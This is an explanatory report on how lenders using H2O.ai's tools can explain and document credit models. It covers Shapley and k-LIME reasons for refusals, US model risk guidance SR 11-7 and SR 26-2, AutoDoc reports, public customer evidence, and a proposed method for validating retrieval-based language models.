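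The sums apply to the features the model uses, which Driverless AI often builds by combining several original inputs. An applicant cannot make sense of a feature called "CVTE:age:income.0", so the software divides its Shapley value equally among the inputs that went into it. If the feature's Shapley value is 5, age and income get 2.5 each.

Splitting the contribution equally can produce the wrong main reason. Suppose revealing age alone would have moved the output by 0.5, income alone by 4.5, and both together by 5. The correct contributions are 0.5 and 4.5. If recent inquiries contributed 3, income should be the main reason, but the equal split gives age and income 2.5 each, so inquiries come first and the other two tie for second. The split can also get directions wrong. If income hurt the applicant and age helped, but the combined feature hurt, both would appear as reasons for the refusal.

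Driverless AI also offers Kernel SHAP, which the user has to enable. It estimates Shapley values for the original inputs directly by changing them in many combinations, scoring each combination with the whole model and fitting a weighted linear regression. This avoids the even split but takes longer. The estimates can mislead when inputs are correlated, because the method may score combinations that rarely occur, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage.

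For original inputs, H2O.ai documents support in the scoring code that lenders deploy only for the even split, which divides a feature's contribution equally among the inputs it was built from. A lender that tests its reasons with Kernel SHAP could therefore send applicants different reasons from the ones it tested. The simplest fix is to train a model in which each feature comes from a single input, so no contribution has to be split.

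### Comparing the two methods

Shapley values explain a decision more faithfully than k-LIME, provided that the lender avoids the even split. They are calculated from the model that made the decision, whereas k-LIME describes a linear approximation of that model.

They also start from a more useful baseline. For a scorecard that adds up points, an input's Shapley value is the applicant's points on that factor minus the baseline group's average, so using all applicants as the baseline reproduces one of the regulation's accepted methods. Driverless AI uses the training data, which for a model that predicts default normally include only people who received credit. Models with interactions between inputs also have no separate points for each factor, so a lender using one has to argue that its results are "substantially similar" to those of an accepted method. A lender can adjust k-LIME to use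 a reference applicant, as in the table above, but its equation describes only one cluster and may not hold for a typical approved applicant.

Neither method guarantees the same reasons when a lender switches to another, equally accurate model. If two credit-scoring models make identical predictions but gender influences only one of them, a faithful method should give different reasons for the same refusal. This instability is legitimate because the notice must describe the model the lender used. k-LIME adds another kind of instability, because an applicant near the edge of a cluster could get different reasons for the same model's decision if the software redrew the clusters.

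### Whether to explain opaque models at all

*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) advises lenders to use these methods together, on models that people can already largely understand. Hall and Gill worked at H2O.ai, yet the paper calls imitation models such as k-LIME's "usually approximate, low-fidelity explainers" and recommends checking them against methods that use the real model. In one test, Hall, Gill and Schmidt fitted a linear model to a simple decision tree's predictions for card customers who were behind on their latest payment. They consider its R² of 0.73 a relatively good fit, but the linear model left about a quarter of the variation unexplained, even though the tree was small enough to read directly.

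The paper's other example shows that a lender can give a refused customer an accurate reason for a poor decision. An unconstrained boosted model relied too heavily on the customer's latest repayment status. It often predicted default for customers who had just paid late but went on to pay, and missed defaults among those who had just paid on time. Shapley values correctly identified repayment status as the model's most important input.

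The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should not rely on explaining opaque models afterwards. She reasons that an explanation matching a model in every case could replace it, so a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it may not know which. She also argues that readable models can usually predict about as well as opaque ones when the data is in tables with meaningful columns.

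This argument is strong for credit, because an explanation method that fails for one applicant in twenty gives that applicant a false notice. The 2020 mortgage study also supports Rudin on accuracy, since its more readable models were only slightly less accurate. But lenders still have choices to make with readable models, because even a scorecard needs a comparison group to rank the reasons. *AI FAQS*, from FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, notes that some developers use explanation methods on readable models for adverse action notices, and calls for more research on whether the combination gives better explanations. For a lender using H2O.ai's software, the safest choice is a constrained model with single-input features and Shapley values to rank them.

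### From ranked numbers to a lawful notice

1. **Find out what caused the refusal.** If an automatic rule rejected the applicant for a past bankruptcy, the notice must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If the applicant passed the model but a loan officer then refused, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
2. **Compare the applicant with a suitable group.** Applicants who just passed and all applicants are the two groups that the commentary accepts. The lender should choose one in advance and use it for everyone.
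3. **Keep only the factors that hurt the applicant.** This requires contributions with their signs, which the rescaled importance figures in Driverless AI leave out.
4. **Add up inputs that measure the same thing.** A card model may have a separate column for each month's repayment status. Each could rank low on its own even if late payment was the main reason overall.
5. **Write specific wording for each factor.** "Excessive obligations in relation to income", from the sample form, suits a debt ratio. Late payments on the lender's own card belong under "poor credit performance with us", not under obligations with others. If no sample phrase fits, the lender has to write its own.
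6. **Check a sample by hand.** A reviewer can use the what-if tool to set each stated factor to the comparison group's level and score the case again. The predicted risk should fall, and usually by more than it does for factors that the notice leaves out. If it rises, as it did when H2O.ai removed its example applicant's debt ratio, the lender should hold the notice until someone has found out why.

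## Documenting and validating a model, and how banks and insurers used the tools

A lender that has compared results across groups and drafted its adverse action reasons still has to show that the model works. Someone other than the developer should be able to check the comparisons, the reasons and the model. For fifteen years, US banks based their approach on a single document issued jointly in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

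### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The regulators wanted banks to control model risk, including the risk that staff apply a sound model to the wrong task, such as scoring small businesses with a model trained on consumer data.

The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers the whole life of a model. Developers should start from a clear purpose, justify their data and method, compare alternatives and find out where the model performs badly. The board and senior managers should set policies, assign responsibilities and keep an inventory of models, and internal auditors should check that staff follow the policies. Documentation should let people unfamiliar with the model understand how it works, its assumptions and its limits.

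Validation has three parts. Evaluating conceptual soundness means checking that the design, data and assumptions make sense. Ongoing monitoring means checking whether the model still suits current customers and conditions. Outcomes analysis means comparing predictions with what happened. Back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, makes this comparison over a period not used to build the model. The regulators warned that good results on data held back during development do not replace back-testing.

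Validators should generally not be the model's developers or users, and should have no stake in approving it. Developers may do some of the validation work, but an independent person has to review it critically and run further tests. The regulators called this "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, validators have the wrong incentives if their bonuses depend on launching the product, and no influence if managers can ignore them. Banks should review each model at least once a year.

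### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with a shorter one, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank may need it if it relies heavily on complex models. Neither text applies to insurers, but an insurer could use the same headings for the written programme that many state regulators expect.

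Under SR 26-2, the effort a bank puts into managing a model should depend on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose (how important that use is). A model that approves most of a bank's credit cards is material. A model that predicts who will open a marketing email is probably immaterial, so the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes in how staff use it. The guidance no longer calls for an annual review, and the agencies now judge validation more by its rigour than by the validators' position in the organisation. They still want reviewers with enough independence to be objective and enough authority to force changes.

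The agencies also say that the guidance, SR 26-2, is not enforceable and that ignoring it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that skips validation and sends applicants false reasons for refusal therefore still has a legal problem.

The agencies now accept that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than assessing the theory behind the design. Boosted trees are an obvious candidate, and the charts in Driverless AI could serve as evidence, although the agencies set no standard of accuracy for them. The agencies have cut the passage on documentation to two sentences and removed the mention of what an outsider should be able to understand. The guidance still covers vendor products, even when the vendor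 keeps its code secret.

SR 26-2 does not address discrimination. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) suggested that regulators clarify when and how lenders should search for less discriminatory models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin on the new guidance, instead withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

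### What AutoDoc produces

AutoDoc began as a feature of Driverless AI. H2O.ai then released it as a separate package for H2O-3 and for scikit-learn, a widely used free library. It documents supervised models, which are trained on past cases with known outcomes, in an editable Word or Markdown file. According to H2O.ai's manual, *Introduction to H2O AutoDoc*, the H2O-3 version accepts boosted trees, random forests, linear models, neural networks and combinations of these, and the scikit-learn version accepts most supervised models.

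The standard report summarises the data, lists the model's settings and gives its accuracy. For H2O-3 models it also explains how the user set data aside for validation. Calibration plots show whether, for example, about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% defaulted. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one input changes. The report also ranks the inputs by importance and describes the alternative models. For Driverless AI models, it explains how the software built each new feature.

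*Automatic Model Documentation with H2O* (Shekhar, 2020), a webinar by an H2O.ai engineer, showed a report on a model that predicts whether a review is positive. Driverless AI tried more than 2,000 features derived from four input columns. It trained 241 models while tuning its settings and another 720 while choosing features. The final version combined two boosted-tree models that used 22 constructed features and none of the original columns. The run took under 24 minutes, and documenting it by hand would take far longer and could easily leave something out.

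The same report gave an AUC of 0.946 from internal validation but no test figure, because the user had not supplied test data. As with H2O-3's search for less disparate models, the best score out of hundreds is probably somewhat too high, so a validator would want a test result as well.

The sections in the report also depend on what the user supplies. Without hold-out data, the report omits the comparison between datasets. If the user documents a saved H2O-3 model without any data, the report also omits the data summary, the partial dependence plots and the Shapley importance figures. Driverless AI leaves out the chart of differences between training and test data when it finds no difference, unless the user asks for the chart. A reader who sees no chart should check whether the software found no difference or the user supplied no test data.

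One optional table gives the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the spread of predictions has moved between two datasets. The usual formula is

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i),

where e_i is the share of the original cases in risk band i and a_i is the share of the newer cases in that band. Suppose 50% of the original cases were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and the newer shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The PSI is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063. Credit analysts commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable. However, the index only registers changes in the mix of predictions. If a recession doubled the default rate in every band but left the applicants' data unchanged, the PSI would be 0 while the model badly underestimated risk.

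A company can replace the standard template with its own and switch sections on or off. In Shekhar's demonstration, a Driverless AI user had to switch on the PSI table. A bank's validators should decide which sections are required, because a developer could otherwise leave out an unflattering chart.

The table below sets AutoDoc's contents against the main topics of SR 26-2.

| SR 26-2 topic | What AutoDoc supplies | What people have to add |
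|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits of use | The prediction target and a description of the data | The decision the model supports, the cut-off, and the products or customers it should not score |
| Conceptual soundness | Settings, features, alternatives tried, importance rankings and partial dependence plots | Reasons for choosing the data and inputs, and a judgement on whether the patterns make sense |
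| Outcomes analysis | Accuracy and calibration on the data supplied | Results from a later period, and the level of error that would trigger action |
| Ongoing monitoring | A baseline for later comparisons | Live data, a schedule and a responsible person |
| Effective challenge | Evidence for a reviewer to examine | An independent reviewer with the standing to demand changes |
| Documentation | A consistent record of how the software built the model | Validation findings, exceptions and fixes; for lenders, the DIA results and the method for choosing adverse action reasons |
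| Vendor products | The software version and the model's settings | Tests of H2O.ai's own software, including its explanations |

The last row is easy to overlook when a bank trains the model itself, but H2O.ai's software still constructed the features and calculated the explanations. A report can accurately record a Shapley value that the software has split misleadingly between two inputs. Validators can read H2O-3's source code. For closed vendor products, the 2011 guidance suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models.

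### Does AutoDoc align a bank with the guidance?

The arguments for AutoDoc are that it saves time and makes reports consistent. H2O.ai says in its manual that documenting a model by hand can take days, and Shekhar said AutoDoc builds 95% of the document. Neither claim is supported by a measurement, but the saving is plausible for a model with thousands of candidate features. AutoDoc also gives every team's report the same structure and avoids typing errors in the settings. In 2011 the regulators noted that developers who know a model well may not appreciate the value of documenting it, and that electronic documentation could help.

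Shekhar went further, saying that companies could submit the report directly to most regulators in the US, India and parts of Asia, and that US authorities had proposed its format. SR 11-7 contains no template, and neither it nor SR 26-2 creates a procedure for submitting every model to a regulator for approval.

The more serious objection is that the developer's own tool cannot supply an independent review. Suppose a bank trained a card model on customers from a year when a payment holiday kept defaults unusually low. AutoDoc could correctly report excellent accuracy and calibration, but only someone who knew about the payment holiday would object that the model will underestimate risk in a normal year. The 2011 guidance called the developer an important source of information but not an "objective or sole source" for judging a model, and the same applies to the developer's software.

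AutoDoc therefore helps with documentation and gives validators evidence, but it does not validate the model. DataRobot, a competitor, offers a similar report. Its *Generate compliance documentation* makes the stronger claim that the report validates a model's conceptual soundness, but also tells users to review the report and show that the model suits its business purpose.

SR 26-2 helps a bank decide how much editing a report needs. A lightly edited report may be enough for an immaterial model, but for a model used to approve loans, the bank should complete everything in the right-hand column of the table.

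### What banks and insurers have shown publicly

H2O.ai names many banks and insurers as customers. Most public accounts describe faster model building or fraud detection. No bank or insurer appears to have published DIA results, adverse action reasons from Driverless AI or an AutoDoc report for a model in use. The results below are H2O.ai's own figures.

| Firm | Use described | Fairness tests, reasons or documentation | Measured result |
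|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | None; staff co-wrote papers on fair lending | Discussed as methods, not shown in use | None |
| Wells Fargo | Data science in general | Interpretability mentioned in general terms | None |
| Capital One | Monitoring mobile logins | None | Caught one surge in logins four minutes before other alarms |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Detecting fraud and scams | None | Fraud down 30%; scam losses down 70% or 76%, as H2O.ai has published both |
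| Equifax | Analytics on its Ignite platform | None | None |
| Zurich | Analytics and risk management with H2O-3 | None | None |
| Progressive | Insurance priced on driving data, fraud, customer losses | None | None |

Discover Financial Services is the closest example on fair lending. Its staff wrote a white paper, *Machine Learning* (2020), with H2O.ai and BLDS, a consultancy that tests for discrimination. The paper sets out common definitions and discusses methods for testing and explaining credit models. Hall and colleagues turned it into a journal article in 2021, with three authors from Discover. The article reviews methods and shows that people at a large card issuer took them seriously, but it does not report that Discover ran H2O.ai's software on its applicants.

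In a June 2017 brief, the chipmaker NVIDIA quoted a Capital One vice-president confirming that the bank used H2O.ai. The quotation is about computing speed and predates both DIA and AutoDoc. The public evidence for Wells Fargo is a talk by two of its managers at an H2O.ai event, *Scaling AI at Wells Fargo* (2023). A firm can evidently be an H2O.ai customer and explain its models with other tools. Wells Fargo also had its own toolkit for building readable models, PiML, which it released free of charge. Equifax had its own technology too, which Hall and colleagues cite as an example of explanation methods already in use in finance.

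More relevant examples come from smaller firms, though H2O.ai is still the source. *AI Drastically Improves Credit Scoring for Consumers* describes Deserve, a card company for students and other people with little credit history. H2O.ai says that Driverless AI cut Deserve's model development from months to weeks and that its explanations helped meet regulatory requirements. The account includes no approval rates by group or sample reasons, and it quotes Deserve's chief executive only on speed and scale. H2O.ai also says that Underwrite.ai, which makes credit decisions for lenders, uses its software to automate adverse action reporting, and that the insurer Jewelers Mutual gives its underwriters decisions with reason codes. These last two are the clearest claims that anyone used the reasons in practice, but H2O.ai does not say how accurate the reasons were.

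On its page *Fair Lending and Loan Predictions*, H2O.ai claims savings of $20 million a year in credit underwriting for one unnamed customer. The outcomes it lists are accurate risk profiles, explanations and profits from the difference between borrowing and lending rates, none of which concerns gaps between groups.

FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), an outside study written with two Stanford professors, evaluated diagnostic tools from seven companies, including H2O.ai, for use on credit models. The study is better evidence about the software than a customer story, but it does not show that any lender relied on the software.

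Lenders may have run the tests without publishing the results. A lender has little to gain from publishing a DIA report that a plaintiff could use, and interviews with practitioners have found that outcome testing is routine for high-risk credit models. But nobody outside these firms can tell whether H2O.ai's tools changed a decision, improved a notice or caught a faulty model.

### Validating language models

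In June 2024 H2O.ai hired Agus Sudjianto as a senior vice-president to develop products for evaluating generative AI, particularly in banking, according to its announcement, *H2O.ai Taps Agus Sudjianto to Make GenAI Trustworthy*. Sudjianto had recently retired as head of corporate model risk at Wells Fargo after more than 11 years, according to UNC Charlotte School of Data Science's *SDS Welcomes Agus Sudjianto as the new Executive in Residence* (2024). Sudjianto had also championed PiML at the bank.

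That November, three H2O.ai authors and two from Wells Fargo proposed a testing method. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, concentrate on systems that search a fixed set of documents and have a language model write an answer from the passages found. A bank could use one to answer staff questions about lending policy. Ordinary validation is hard to apply because a question can have many acceptable answers. The fixed set of documents narrows the problem, and the proposed test runs as follows:

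1. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar passages into topics.
2. The tester samples passages from every topic, so that the test also covers rare subjects.
3. A language model writes questions from those passages, ranging from simple facts to questions that need several sources.
4. Automatic scores measure whether the system found relevant passages, whether they support the answer, and whether the answer is complete and addresses the question. Further scores cover toxicity, bias and privacy.
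5. People judge a sample of the answers, and the tester adjusts the automatic scores to match their judgements.
6. The tester looks for weak topics and tries hostile or unfamiliar questions.

The fifth step includes conformal prediction, which replaces a single score with a set of plausible human verdicts. In its standard form, the tester takes n answers that people have judged and measures how badly the automatic score fits each verdict. The tester then ranks these misfits from smallest to largest and uses number k as the cut-off, where

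k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 judged answers and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. For a new answer, the set contains every verdict whose misfit is within the cut-off, and it will include the true human verdict at least 90% of the time on average. If the set contains both "supported" and "unsupported", a person should read the answer. This guarantee requires new cases to resemble the judged ones, and questions that a language model writes from policy documents may be tidier than the ones staff ask.

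Sudjianto and colleagues reject the common shortcut of having one language model grade another. They argue that the two models may share misconceptions and that a bank would struggle to explain the grades. Their own scores are easier to inspect but not fully transparent, because embeddings also come from neural networks and a language model still writes the questions. The validation therefore depends heavily on how carefully people judge the sample.

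For banks, this work is voluntary. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from SR 26-2, calling them novel and rapidly evolving, and told banks to decide on suitable controls through their own governance. In April 2026 they said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. The exclusion will be awkward to apply where banks use the two kinds of model together. If a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes the income figures to a boosted-tree credit model, SR 26-2 covers only the credit model. But its validators have to assess the quality of its inputs, so they would need to test how accurately the language model reads payslips.
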